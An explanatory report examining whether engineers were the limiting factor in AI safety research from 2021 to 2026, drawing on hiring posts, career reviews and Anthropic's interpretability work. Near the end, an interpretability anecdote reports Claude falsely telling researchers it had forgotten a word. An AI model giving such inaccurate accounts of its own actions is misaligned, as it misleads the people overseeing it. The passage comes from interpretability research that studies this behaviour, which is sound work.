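# Were research engineers the bottleneck for AI safety? The claim, the evidence and its effect on training programmes

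## The claim and what it means to call engineers a bottleneck

Technical AI safety research is the search for methods that keep AI systems from behaving in dangerous ways that nobody intended, or from helping people who intend harm. Researchers do it at AI companies, universities and non-profits. The field is small. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, estimated in *AI safety technical research* that in 2022 around 300 people worked on technical ways to reduce existential risks from AI, meaning risks to civilisation as a whole.

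In November 2021, Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* that a shortage of such engineers was limiting Anthropic's safety work, and that people at several other organisations felt the same. Career advisers repeated the claim, and funders paid for courses to train more engineers. Whether the claim was right depends partly on evidence about research and hiring, and partly on what "bottleneck" means, because people in the field have used the word for at least four different things.

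### Why safety research came to need engineers

Safety research ranges from theory to experiment. Theoretical researchers reason about systems that do not exist yet. They look for a property that a safe system should have, then try to design an algorithm with that property or a way to check for it. Many spend much of their time proving theorems. Empirical researchers work on existing models. They might test whether a model can deceive, study the inside of a neural network to learn how it arrives at an answer, or train a model to be harder to misuse.

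Jones traced the growth of the empirical side of AI safety to GPT-3, a language model released by OpenAI in 2020 that did surprisingly well at a broad range of tasks. He reasoned that GPT-3 might not be a threat itself, but it might already have some of the faults that people feared in later systems, and fixing them in GPT-3 might help to fix them later. Safety researchers who had only been able to predict problems could now run experiments. But the experiments needed custom software, in projects of hundreds of thousands to millions of lines of code, and few people in AI safety had learned to handle such projects.

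So the claim about engineers concerns empirical research. There was very little theoretical work for them. Charlie Rogers-Smith (2022), in *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment*, knew of only one organisation, the Alignment Research Center, that employed people to carry out theoretical projects led by someone else.

### Who does what

A software engineer builds the tools that researchers use. Rogers-Smith, who took most of his job descriptions from the safety researcher Rohin Shah, gives two examples: writing a framework for neural networks too large to fit on one graphics chip, and reorganising a codebase so that experiments go faster. Some of this work requires no knowledge of machine learning. Anthropic has advertised such a job as *Senior+ Software Engineer, Research Tools*.

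A research engineer builds and runs experiments, usually within a research team. FAR.AI, a safety non-profit, describes the role in its advert *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*. The engineer writes scalable implementations of machine-learning algorithms, uses them to run experiments, helps to analyse and write up the results, and receives credit as an author.

Chip Huyen writes in *Research scientist vs. research engineer* that research scientists traditionally come up with original ideas, which research engineers then test. She adds that scientists, unlike engineers, typically need a doctorate or first-author papers at leading conferences. On some teams, she writes, there is no difference between the two roles.

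A research lead chooses the questions and directs other people's work. The term refers to this function more than to a job title. Rogers-Smith writes that leads add value mainly by picking good projects and contributors mainly by carrying projects out quickly, though each needs some of the other's skill. A lead in empirical research needs strong research taste (the ability to pick promising questions, scope projects and set priorities without constant guidance) but only moderate programming skill. Most leads have doctorates. An engineer can also grow into the role on the job, but with less time for research than a doctoral student would have.

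Labs divide these roles differently. In 2022 DeepMind had separate titles for scientists and engineers and required a doctorate only of scientists. Either could lead a project after persuading a manager and collaborators, but DeepMind explicitly expected only scientists to do so. OpenAI and Anthropic gave both the title "Member of Technical Staff". Anthropic told applicants on its *Join the team* page that the boundary between engineering and research had dissolved, and Jones offered anecdotes to the same effect: the GPT-3 paper's first two authors were engineers, and one of Anthropic's purest researchers had spent a week rewriting a communication protocol.

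The blurring has limits, because frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, do separate research roles from implementation roles in safety. John Teichman of MATS Research, which runs a mentored fellowship in AI safety, reported this after interviewing 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. He found that people in research roles try out new ideas, while people in implementation roles build those ideas into a commercial model without making it worse at anything else. Implementation takes senior software engineering, and the labs rely heavily on their existing engineers for it. "Engineer" may therefore mean someone who runs experiments or someone who gets safety features into a product, and evidence that one kind is scarce is weak evidence that the other is.

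### Four meanings of "bottleneck"

Strictly, a bottleneck is the input whose increase would raise output most, given the amounts of the other inputs. 80,000 Hours uses nearly the same definition in *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'*. It had promoted the idea of talent gaps since 2015, and wrote the article to clear up confusion that it admitted it had partly caused. In everyday use, the word "bottleneck" has a broader meaning.

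Some people who call engineers a bottleneck mean that there are many vacancies for them. The number of vacancies for each role depends on how many people employers plan to add, and so on how they structure their teams. A lab that puts four engineers under each lead will advertise four engineering posts and one lead post when it opens a new team, even if it could fill all four engineering posts in a week.

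Others mean that posts are hard to fill. 80,000 Hours thinks this is usually because the employer wants a very specific profile, and it notes that a shortage does not make the jobs easy to get. If a typical employer accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, one that is three times as willing to hire still accepts only 3% to 30%. A long search also does not prove that the hire would add much, since a lab can spend a year looking for a specialist who would make only a small difference to its research.

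The value of one more hire is closest to the strict definition of a bottleneck, but it is hard to measure. Organisations surveyed by 80,000 Hours were willing to pay a lot to keep people they had recently hired, but as 80,000 Hours points out, this doesn't imply that they should have been hiring more. The employer has already found and trained the person it wants to keep, whereas a new hire means another search, with its own costs, delays and risk of a bad choice.

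Teams are also limited in how fast they can grow. GiveWell, a charity evaluator, explained in *We can't (simply) buy capacity* (2013) why it was not expanding faster although it had the money. Senior staff had to train, assess and manage each newcomer before they could rely on that person's work, so hiring often reduced capacity in the short term. The problem was mild for well-defined tasks such as bookkeeping and severe for research, where good work is hard to specify in advance.

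Safety organisations have run into the same limit. FAR.AI advertised for research engineers but planned to grow "more aggressively" only after it had taken on more managers. 80,000 Hours lists a strong need for researchers and engineers as an attraction of a safety career, and lists as a drawback a shortage of managers that makes jobs hard to get. A field may have plenty of useful work for engineers but too few people to supervise it.

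### An invented example

Suppose each research lead in a lab can direct four engineers, and engineers without direction produce nothing useful. If the lab has *E* engineers and *L* leads, the number of engineers doing useful work is the smaller of *E* and 4*L*. With three leads, at most 12 engineers can do useful work.

With eight engineers, the lab's three leads can direct four more. A ninth engineer would add a full person's worth of experiments, while a fourth lead would add none, because the existing leads can already direct everyone. The lab is therefore right to call engineers the bottleneck.

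Now the lab hires four engineers. All twelve places are full, and a thirteenth engineer would sit idle. Only another lead can raise output. She opens four new places, and output can climb from twelve to sixteen as engineers fill them. If the lab already has a thirteenth engineer, she raises output on her first day; otherwise it stays at twelve until another engineer arrives. The scarce input has changed from engineers to leads because the lab acted on a correct diagnosis.

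When the lab has twelve engineers, whether they are its bottleneck depends on which of the four meanings is used. To open a fourth team, it advertises for one lead and four engineers, so the vacancies suggest that it mostly lacks engineers. If the engineering posts fill within a month but the search for a lead takes a year, leads are harder to hire. One more engineer would add nothing to the lab's output, but losing one would reduce it by a twelfth, so an interviewer who asks only about the loss could wrongly conclude that the lab should hire more engineers. The lab's growth depends on how quickly it can hire leads or promote its own engineers to lead teams.

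Real teams are less rigid. Teichman's interviewees said that a senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before quality falls, even when there is money to hire more. But that number surely varies with the juniors, because an experienced engineer needs less of a lead's time than a novice does. If all the engineers were experienced enough for each lead to direct six, the same three leads would have room for eighteen, and the lab with twelve would be short of engineers again. A lab can therefore turn away beginners and truthfully say that it wants more great engineers.

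### Experts and beginners

Jones's claim was about excellent engineers, and he wrote for people who could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine-learning library or fix a serious bug in one. One reader was surprised to hear of a shortage, because most of the people at the meetups he attended seemed to be software engineers. Jones replied that part of the explanation was that Anthropic was looking for "very, very good software engineers". He had meant to publish a companion post on how to reach that level, but found the subject much harder than he expected.

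The claim that beginners should learn to code for the sake of AI safety is a different one. It also depends on beginners being able to reach the standard and on the shortage lasting until they do. 80,000 Hours is cautious about whether the shortage will last. It observes that employers often talk about their needs over the next year or so, while someone building up skills should be thinking 5 to 20 years ahead, and it had seen some positions go from hard to fill to oversubscribed within a couple of years. If the teachers are the same engineers the labs are short of, teaching also takes up time they could spend on safety work.

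Training was aimed at both audiences from the start. On 3 November 2021, almost three weeks before Jones's post, Habryka and Buck (2021) published *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* on behalf of Redwood Research and Lightcone Infrastructure. They offered about 20 people three weeks of intensive training in modern machine-learning engineering, taught by engineers from alignment organisations. They wanted technical talent rather than complete novices, and hoped to attract students and young professionals as well as people with a track record in the field.

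Rogers-Smith quotes a remark from Anthropic that the hard part is a long history of writing code and learning from it, whereas "ML is the easy bit, we can teach that". If so, a three-week course in machine learning suits a programmer with ten years' experience who has never trained a neural network, but a student who takes it will still lack the programming experience. 80,000 Hours similarly advised that strong software engineers could apply for empirical research jobs immediately, even without a background in machine learning, while other people might need several years to prepare.

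### The claim from 2021 to 2026

The first strong statements of the claim appeared in November 2021, a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They described a small field whose members had only recently begun to experiment on large language models. In 2022 Rogers-Smith referred his readers to Jones's post and to MLAB. 80,000 Hours was recommending the career to engineers by 2023, along with the warning about managers.

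Employers' accounts became more detailed after that. In May 2024 MATS published its first report on the hiring needs of safety teams. It divided researchers into Iterators, who run experiments quickly within an existing line of research, Connectors, who open new lines, and Amplifiers, who manage, coordinate and communicate. Teichman updated the report with interviews at the end of 2025 and found that technical organisations still strongly preferred Iterators, but that a shortage of senior people to supervise juniors was a major limit on their growth. Most of these organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years as AI systems took over more of the routine experimental work.

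Shah, by then head of AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave a different answer in the same months. In an interview recorded on 4 December 2025, he told Robert Wiblin that his team had plenty of ideas and that the difficulty was building them into Gemini, the company's main model, without damaging something else. Over the previous year or two, he said, the team had come to need more software engineering and less machine-learning research. The two accounts are compatible, since Shah was describing one team inside a very large company and Teichman was drawing on 23 interviews across the field, but they suggest different advice for newcomers.

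*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) draws on posts and documents about hiring in the field, gathered in late April 2026 and written over roughly the previous three years. In technical research, it reports a strong supply of young researchers and a shortage of senior ones who could mentor them, with research managers particularly hard to find.

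## What labs, career advisers and funders said

### Jones's post and its purpose

Jones published *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers* on 23 November 2021, while Anthropic was hiring. He described engineers as a bottleneck in the strict sense, writing that Anthropic would always like more researchers and operations staff but that a lack of engineers was what limited its safety work.

His main reason was that prototypes had become harder to build. In older research organisations, researchers wrote a rough prototype and handed it to engineers to clean up, which works if an idea can be tested in a thousand lines of code. Experiments on models like GPT-3 involved huge codebases, so even a rough prototype took serious engineering. Jones thought many engineers still had the old arrangement in mind, so they avoided engineering jobs and applied for research posts instead. In his view, they did worse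 because the labs then judged them on skills that were not their best.

Jones's test was whether readers could write a substantial pull request (a proposed change that maintainers review before accepting) for a major machine-learning library. He said anyone who could do this for PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, could probably do it for Anthropic's internal code, and that the major safety labs would "want to interview you today". When he met people in person, he also asked for their thoughts on AI and the future, and hoped for a careful answer. He did not ask for publications or research ideas. Every engineer then at Anthropic had been a great software engineer before joining AI safety.

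Six days after the post appeared, Jones sent the Women in Machine Learning mailing list a message headed *AI Safety Needs Great Engineers / Engineering at Anthropic* (2021), in which he called the post a "long-form pitch for the role" and linked to the job advert. The post ends with a list of groups to apply to. That list now includes Apollo Research, which opened in 2023, so the post was still serving as a recruiting notice more than a year after it appeared.

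Jones was recruiting, so he would have known which posts were hard to fill and also had a reason to exaggerate. That doesn't make him wrong, and he could have appealed for researchers instead, since Anthropic wanted them too. But his evidence was his own judgement about one lab and what he had heard from other organisations, which he did not name. He gave no figures for vacancies, applicants or delayed projects. A commenter who worked at Cohere, which builds language models, gave him some support, writing in a personal capacity that this kind of talent was one of the major bottlenecks for Cohere's growing safety team.

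The shortage also depended on the terms of the job, since Anthropic was short of great engineers who would accept them. It required people to work in its office, and Jones told a commenter from Ukraine that this was unlikely to change soon. Another commenter, an experienced engineer, did not apply because childcare left time only for part-time remote work.

### 80,000 Hours and its witnesses

Ten weeks after Jones's post, the career advisers at 80,000 Hours made the same claim. Their career review *Software engineering* (Hilton, 2022) described a shortage of software engineers "at the cutting edge of research into AI safety". Hilton's argument was mostly about cost. A single experiment on a very large neural network can cost millions of dollars, so an engineer who makes experiments even slightly more efficient saves a lot of money. Labs also needed engineers to keep results secure, because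 a finding that helps safety may also help others build a more dangerous system.

When 80,000 Hours posted the review on the Effective Altruism Forum, it added an estimate from Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic, that the company's systems researcher could easily make it at least 10% more efficient. For a lab with a budget of $20 million a year, that would be worth $2 million, far more than most engineers earn.

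This is a good argument for hiring the first such engineer but a weaker one for hiring the next, who has to look for savings in a system a colleague has already improved. The savings also lead to more safety research only if the lab is short of money or computing power. A lab short of ideas worth testing gains much less from cheaper experiments.

Hilton also reported that the experts 80,000 Hours had spoken to expected engineering to remain "a key bottleneck in AI safety research for many years". He did not name them, but he thanked 13 people for discussions and comments. Six of the 13 (Jones, Nova DasSarma, Kamal Ndousse, Ben Mann, Tom Conerly and Zac Hatfield-Dodds) are listed as Anthropic authors on *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the same month. The other seven may have included safety experts from elsewhere,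 but some of them may have advised on biosecurity or charity websites, which the review also covers.

If colleagues at the same company count as one source, the 13 people make up at most eight sources, and perhaps only one of those had direct knowledge of hiring for AI safety. The two publications were not independent either. Jones sent readers to 80,000 Hours for advice on learning software engineering, and 80,000 Hours consulted Jones. A reader of both could easily have thought that a second organisation had confirmed the claim.

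The Anthropic paper by Ganguli and colleagues also suggests which engineers were scarce. They name engineering talent, along with money, as a barrier to building large models, and the skills they list include distributed systems, cluster management and low-level programming of graphics chips. About ten years earlier, they note, a graduate student had trained AlexNet, one of the larger AI models of its time, on a desktop computer with two graphics chips. Part of Anthropic's shortage was therefore probably of people to build and run the models its researchers would experiment on. A safety group that worked on someone else's finished model would have needed fewer such engineers.

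Hilton addressed a wider audience than Jones had. He repeated the test about a major machine-learning library for people who were ready to apply, but he also suggested that people with no programming experience might start learning, because the community working to help future generations would grow and need more software. He said that an engineer at a large technology company takes five to eight years to reach a senior position, so a beginner who followed his advice in 2022 and soon found such a job would become senior between 2027 and 2030. The forecast of "many years" mattered more to that person than the shortage in 2022, but it was the part of the claim with the least evidence.

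80,000 Hours had a different emphasis in a separate 2023 review of technical safety research. It rated research leads as "probably higher-impact in general", although it thought that a person's fit for the role mattered more. The reviewers were Rohin Shah of DeepMind, Adam Gleave, who helped to lead the Fund for Alignment Research, and Jacob Hilton. None of them was among the 13 people consulted the year before.

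The two reviews can both be right, since a lead may do more good than an engineer even at a lab that is short of engineers. But someone deciding which skills to build could draw opposite lessons from them. 80,000 Hours has kept both online and has updated some of the older one's wording, for example by changing "labs" to "companies", but it has not changed that review's claim of a shortage or its forecast.

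### What other employers advertised for

On 29 November 2021, the day of Jones's message to the mailing list, *Redwood Research is hiring for several roles* (Jack R and billzito, 2021) listed five openings in order of how much Redwood wanted more applications. A generalist came first and research and engineering staff second, ahead of two managers for Redwood's shared office and a sous-chef. The following spring, Redwood ran a hiring round for operations staff and mentioned technical roles only briefly.

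Jones had named Redwood as a place where engineers should apply. Redwood did want engineers, but they don't seem to have been the people it found hardest to attract. The order could mean that generalists were more valuable to Redwood, or only that it already had plenty of technical applicants. Redwood also warned that the order might change within a month.

DeepMind's need for the kind of engineer Jones described depended on the research. *DeepMind is hiring for the Scalable Alignment and Alignment Teams* (Shah and Irving, 2022) invited applications from research scientists, research engineers and software engineers. One team applied promising methods to the company's strongest language models and wanted engineers with experience of high-performance computing or large shared codebases. The other ran many small projects, some purely conceptual. DeepMind told applicants for its research-engineer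 post that many of its projects used smaller models and were "less of an engineering challenge".

DeepMind's test was also different from Jones's. DeepMind would probably interview a research engineer who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. This tests research practice as much as software skill, because the applicant has to work out the paper's method and get the same result. DeepMind expected competition for the jobs, but said people often overestimated its requirements.

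The best support for Jones from outside the big labs came from people who led research but lacked staff. In July 2022 the Fund for Alignment Research (FAR) announced that it would supply safety researchers with "a technical team as a service". Its founders were four researchers who had recently finished doctorates or were still working on them. They had noticed that many academic and independent researchers wanted collaborators but had no means of hiring them, and that many talented people wanted to work on safety but did not have a way to enter the field. FAR therefore recruited research engineers and lent them to researchers free of charge.

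Particular projects did lack engineers, but FAR's founders thought this was because there was no organisation to employ suitable people, not because there were too few of them. FAR (now FAR.AI) grew to 12 full-time staff. By the time of its advert *Research Engineer (Expression of Interest)*, it was interviewing only candidates who were an exceptional fit.

In November 2022 Ought, the company behind the research assistant Elicit, broadened Jones's claim to "great product builders", including designers, product managers and web developers. Ought argued that researchers now had concrete ideas for safer AI and that somebody had to turn them into working systems. Like Jones, it was recruiting, and it wanted, for instance, a front-end developer who could display a very long chain of machine reasoning so that users could follow it. Such work is clearly useful, but Ought did not try to show that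 product builders were scarce, or that a lack of them held back research more than a lack of other staff.

OpenAI made the largest public commitment of the period in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), which announced a team that would try to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The announcement asked for "outstanding new researchers and engineers" and advertised posts for research engineers, research scientists and research managers. If it favoured any group, it was machine learning experts, including those who had never worked on safety.

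OpenAI's Superalignment team had few places to offer. Jan Leike, who co-led it, told Daniel Filan in episode 24 of the podcast *AXRP* (2023) that it had about 20 people and might have 30 by the end of the year. He thought it unlikely to pass a hundred within its four-year schedule. The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then run it at a scale Leike expected to equal millions of virtual employees. OpenAI was therefore hiring engineers partly so that human labour would limit the research less, and its schedule fits badly with the forecast of a shortage lasting many years.

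Nearly all the employers in later job notices wanted people who could engineer, but none repeated Jones's ranking of engineers above researchers. Google DeepMind's *The GDM AGI Safety Alignment Team is Hiring for Applied Interpretability* sought both scientists and engineers for a new group that would use the internal workings of models to make products safer. The ideal candidate had machine-learning engineering experience. *Good job opportunities for helping with the most important century* listed openings across the field. Its engineering posts were at the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body, and METR, a non-profit that tests what models can do. Its posts at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI were in alignment research and preparing for dangerous capabilities.

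### What funders paid for

Some funders paid for people to retrain. In its 2022 review, 80,000 Hours told experienced software engineers that the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund might support them while they learned machine learning. One person who asked about DeepMind's openings was halfway through a six-month grant from the Long-Term Future Fund to move from general machine learning into safety. Funders later also backed courses, including ARENA, a London bootcamp for research engineers.

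A funder could make these grants without believing that engineers were the scarcest people in the field. 80,000 Hours described the two funds as supporting any skills relevant to helping future generations, with machine learning as one example. Short grants are also better suited to training engineers, because six months of study can turn a good programmer into a useful machine-learning engineer but will rarely turn anyone into a research lead. A funder who thought that leads were scarcer might still have paid to train engineers, because that was the training available.

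Open Philanthropy, a large funder, probably had little capacity to form its own view of the field's staffing in the first year after Jones's post. Its grantmaker for technical AI safety recounts in *New roles on my team* that three colleagues left for other roles in 2021. For a while nobody was in overall charge, and one person handled the bigger grants, such as Redwood's, while another handled the smaller ones. The grantmaker began making grants in October 2022 and soon had to spend all their time on emergency grants to organisations that had relied on the FTX Future Fund, a charitable fund that had collapsed. A more normal programme began only around the end of January 2023.

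### How readers took the claim

One commenter on Jones's post had a software background and was unsure whether to become a research scientist or a research engineer. The commenter had read in an older document that both were scarce, concluded from Jones that engineers were now scarcer, and leaned towards engineering, partly because of its lower barrier to entry. That was a fair reading of the post, but it generalised from one employer's account of its needs to the whole field. Although engineering did not require a doctorate, Jones's standard was still high.

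Other readers noticed the high standard first. One, a self-taught web programmer who had spent four years looking for a way into machine learning or AI safety, complained that people in the field kept calling the situation an emergency while implying that only a 99th-percentile programmer in the right place could do anything about it. Another had been rejected for a research job at Anthropic five minutes before commenting, and decided to take Jones's post as the explanation.

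Excellent engineers had their own reasons to hesitate before changing jobs. An engineer with hiring experience at a big technology company described some of them in a reply to the forum version of the 80,000 Hours review. The engineer guessed that someone who left such a company for a young altruistic organisation and returned two years later would lose about $2 million in lifetime earnings, and that the new organisation had perhaps a one-in-five chance of surviving for five years and being effective. These were admittedly intuitions, and they apply less to the leading AI labs, which paid comparably to big technology firms. But if employers could not persuade excellent engineers to move, a course for novices would not have solved their problem.

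Some people also heard that talent was scarce but could not tell what kind was needed. An experienced software engineer in Japan spent about 15 hours reading about AI safety organisations and ended up with more questions. Most of the organisations were advertising for engineers, but very few engineers had written about what they did all day. A research engineer who had recently joined DeepMind's alignment team replied that the people who make it possible to train and run large models were in especially high demand. The research engineer also warned that a team with 100 qualified applicants might be able to take on only a handful a year, because it lacked people to manage them. This puzzled the engineer in Japan, who had understood that the field was short of talent.

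### Would more engineers speed up the wrong work?

An engineer who speeds up AI research may also make AI more dangerous. People in the field worry that safety engineers end up doing capabilities work, which makes systems more powerful rather than safer. A commenter on Jones's post cited the argument that OpenAI might have increased the overall risk from AI, and asked why anyone should expect the engineers' work to reduce it.

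Hilton raised the problem himself and called it a serious risk. He admitted that 80,000 Hours was unsure exactly which projects an engineer should avoid, but said the experts he had consulted expected that most projects outside safety would probably do no harm. One reader took the passage to mean that much of the danger lay in safety work. Someone replying on behalf of the review explained that the warning was about people who take ordinary AI engineering jobs to gain experience.

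That leaves out the engineer who joins a safety team at a frontier lab, which is the job Jones was advertising. If an engineer there makes the lab's training code 10% more efficient, the safety researchers can run more experiments, but if the rest of the company uses the same code, it can also train a stronger model for the same money. An engineer who builds a test for deception helps the company's other work much less. The objection is therefore strongest for infrastructure engineers, the group Anthropic most clearly lacked.

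The weight of this objection depends on whether the lab would have found an equally good engineer without her. If it would have, she contributes little to the lab's progress or to safety. If engineers really were the bottleneck, she contributes a lot to both, so people who accept the strongest form of Jones's claim have the most reason to worry about the objection. They can reply that safety researchers need powerful models to study and that what they learn is worth the acceleration, but Hilton did not make that case in his review.

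One commenter on the review thought that few jobs did as much harm as non-safety jobs at companies like OpenAI and DeepMind, and doubted that a junior engineer could reform such a company. The head of the 80,000 Hours job board replied that the board listed several technical posts mainly because they built skills and connections, not because the work itself would help.

80,000 Hours kept the warning as the field grew. In its 2023 review, it told readers to think carefully before joining a leading lab. In August 2026, it still listed "a real risk of doing harm" among the drawbacks of technical safety research. It added that researchers disagree so deeply about methods that some believe others' safety strategies increase the danger.

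### The advice in 2025 and 2026

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, still gives engineers much the same message. In a post that cites research from 2025, it tells graduates of its technical course that "AI safety needs excellent software engineers" and that engineers can start without deep knowledge of machine learning. It also recommends reading Jones, among other engineers.

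BlueDot describes the work more specifically than Jones did. An engineer might scale an experiment from 1,000 examples to millions, or raise the use of expensive graphics chips from 30% to 90% of capacity. Many researchers lose time when a long series of tests fails overnight, and an engineer can make the software retry the failed parts automatically. Other engineers can improve the shared tools that researchers use to test models or examine their internal workings. Someone who wants to design new training methods or lead a line of research will need to know far more machine learning.

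A BlueDot post advises engineers to start applying now, saying that many organisations want engineers even if they haven't advertised. It gives no numbers to support this. Its author is neither an engineer nor a safety researcher, and relied on the experience of seven people in or near the field.

80,000 Hours still encourages strong software engineers to apply immediately, but the shortages it has described recently are of other kinds of people. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports a survey of people who run organisations in the field. The hardest people to find were good chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Engineers were not on the list, but the survey covered policy organisations as well as technical ones, so the combined results could have hidden a shortage of engineers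 at a few labs. 80,000 Hours' *Scaling organisations making AI go well* says that organisations often struggle to fill senior posts in management and operations.

The labs' adverts have changed more in how they describe the work than in the job titles. In 2026 OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* role was open to both research engineers and research scientists. The advert describes someone who can start from a vague question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, build and run the experiment, and decide what the evidence supports. Of these skills, Jones's pull-request test covered only the ability to build.

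80,000 Hours now also gives its readers a reason to doubt that any technical shortage will last. In a 2026 summary of its updated career advice, Qureshi writes that people should take seriously the possibility that AI research will be automated within the next few years, a view based on conversations with researchers at Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. The advice covers timelines ranging from a couple of years to a few decades for AI to outperform people at most tasks. The longest would give a beginner time to become the kind of engineer Jones wanted, but the shortest would end before the five to eight years that Hilton allowed for reaching a senior post.

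## Research projects where engineering was, and was not, the limit

Employers who are hiring have a reason to exaggerate how short of engineers they are. Finished research is a better test of whether engineers were the bottleneck, because it leaves a record of what people had to build and what still held them up afterwards. Anthropic left an unusually full record of its work on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network.

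### What Anthropic had to build

In October 2023 Anthropic's interpretability team published a method for picking out recognisable concepts inside a tiny language model with one layer and 512 neurons. Nobody knew whether it would work on a large model, since the engineering might be impractical or large models might work differently. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic's customers were using at the time.

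A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a long list of numbers called activations. A single number rarely stands for one concept, probably because the model stores more concepts than it has numbers for. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. It is trained to reproduce the original numbers closely while using few features. Ideally, people can recognise what a feature stands for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or a security flaw in code. Templeton and colleagues trained three autoencoders, the largest with about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token.

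The autoencoder has to see activations in random order, or it learns patterns that come only from the order. Anthropic's *The engineering challenges of scaling interpretability*, a post from later in 2024, explains how difficult the shuffling became. At first the data fitted on one graphics chip and shuffling was trivial. When it outgrew the chip, the team wrote a quick fix in which many jobs each read the whole dataset and wrote out a share of the shuffled result. This took hours, and later days. By the 2023 paper, the team had 100 terabytes of activations to shuffle.

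The team found a better method in a blog post and extended it. Each job now reads only its own part of the data, shuffles it and deals it out into, say, a hundred files. Together, the first files from all the jobs hold a random hundredth of the data, which the team can shuffle separately. The same is true of the second files and the rest. If a hundredth is still too big for one machine's memory, the team repeats the procedure. In Anthropic's example, each job can hold 100 gigabytes, so two passes are enough for 10 terabytes and three for a petabyte. The team's 100 terabytes would also take three. Anthropic says the problem was not novel. It was one of many that the team had to solve quickly so that the research could continue.

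To find out what each of millions of features responded to, the team also wanted to display the passages that activated it most, out of a dataset of 100 million tokens. Finding the top tokens was fairly easy to divide among machines. Showing the words around them was harder, because the passages for any one feature were scattered across the dataset and a machine had to fetch data from all over it. The team added a step that goes through the dataset in order and stores the necessary activations by group of features.

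### Who did the work

*Scaling Monosemanticity* has 26 authors, and its detailed statement of who did what lists 14 of them under infrastructure, tools and core algorithms. Jonathan Marcus built the core of a system for running many interdependent jobs on a computing cluster, and wrote the new shuffle with help from Tom Conerly. Adly Templeton split the autoencoder across several chips. Andy Jones, who had written the 2021 post about great engineers, extended the software so that researchers could record a model's activations and inject altered ones. This let them test whether a feature causes the behaviour it seems to represent.

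The statement gives no job titles, and the work does not divide neatly into research and engineering. Templeton and Conerly, the first two authors, built much of the infrastructure and also ran many of the experiments that improved the training method. Anthropic states in an advert for a research scientist on the team that every member writes code and runs experiments. The paper is therefore better evidence that the team needed engineering skill than that it needed people with the title of engineer.

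The infrastructure also helped people who had not built it. Eight authors found the features most relevant to safety, such as those for deception and biological weapons, and only one of the eight is on the infrastructure list. Once the tools existed, some experiments took very little work. One took a simple prompt and someone who noticed the right feature. The team asked Claude to forget a word, and Claude said it had, although its design makes this impossible. The researchers noticed that a feature for internal conflict was active just before the answer and turned it up to twice its maximum. Claude then revealed the word and explained that it could not forget.

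### Essential engineers and scarce managers

In a comment on MATS's 2024 report on hiring needs, a member of Anthropic's interpretability team objected that the report undervalued research engineers. The commenter wrote that *Scaling Monosemanticity* would have been "completely, 100% impossible" without them, and referred readers to the paper's statement of contributions.

The statement supports this, but an input can be essential without being the bottleneck. The paper also required Claude 3 Sonnet and a lot of computing power, and it might have failed without Trenton Bricken's idea for changing the penalty on features. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published the month before the paper, the team said this was probably its most important change since 2023. Under the old set-up, large autoencoders often had many features that were nearly identical or never activated.

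The commenter did not think that engineers were the team's most important hire, and began by quoting the same April update, in which the team ranked managers first. The team expected its growth to be "bottlenecked on management capacity" and had found managers hard to hire. It wanted someone who had worked in research or engineering, was good at managing people and projects, and was enthusiastic about its research agenda.

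The two statements are compatible because one is about a finished paper and the other is about how fast the team could grow. The team had hired ten people in 2023 and held 17 of what Anthropic estimated were perhaps 50 full-time posts in this kind of interpretability. A respondent for the MATS report pointed out that one manager makes room for five to ten more hires. A lab's most urgent need can therefore be a manager, even if it needs more engineers overall.

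Later in 2024, Anthropic was looking for at least five senior engineers and two managers for its interpretability team, and predicted that engineering would be "one of the major bottlenecks" to progress in interpretability. By January 2026, it was still recruiting engineers and scientists for the team but was advertising no posts for research managers, previously the role it had advertised most urgently. It may have hired its managers, promoted them from within or slowed its growth.

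### What more engineers could not have fixed

Engineering allowed Templeton and colleagues to train an autoencoder with 34 million features, but about 65% of those features never activated in a test on 10 million tokens, compared with 2% in the smallest autoencoder. The team thought it quite likely that they were orders of magnitude short of finding all the features in Claude. Finding them all with the same method would have taken much more computing power than training Claude did. Faster code would not have closed a gap that size, and the team concluded that the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

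The team already had one candidate, which used information about how each feature affects the model's output. In the April update, the team said it had briefly tried the idea on a one-layer model, with inconclusive results. It said it might not return to the idea for months and suggested that someone outside Anthropic could take it up. A test on a one-layer model doesn't need a giant shuffle, so the limit was probably researchers' time.

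The team also had no direct way to measure success. It wanted features that people could understand, but it trained autoencoders to reproduce activations using few features, which does not guarantee that people can understand them. One alternative penalty improved the measurable scores but made the features harder to interpret, and the team did not know why. An engineer can make such an experiment run faster, but somebody still has to decide what would count as a good result.

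Anthropic says that many research ideas fail, so the team does not invest heavily in infrastructure for an idea until it sees some success. Engineering therefore became a limit on this project only after research had produced something that seemed worth scaling. By July 2025, however, Neel Nanda, who runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, considered sparse autoencoders, the method the project scaled up, overrated. If he is right, some of the engineers' time would have been better spent on other work, and better direction would have helped more than extra engineers.

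### Results that needed little engineering

Anthropic says it needed "relatively little engineering" for its early interpretability papers. One of them, *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), used very small networks to show that a network can store more features than it has dimensions. Templeton and colleagues credit the paper with prompting attempts to separate those features. Those attempts led to their own 2024 project, which needed much more engineering.

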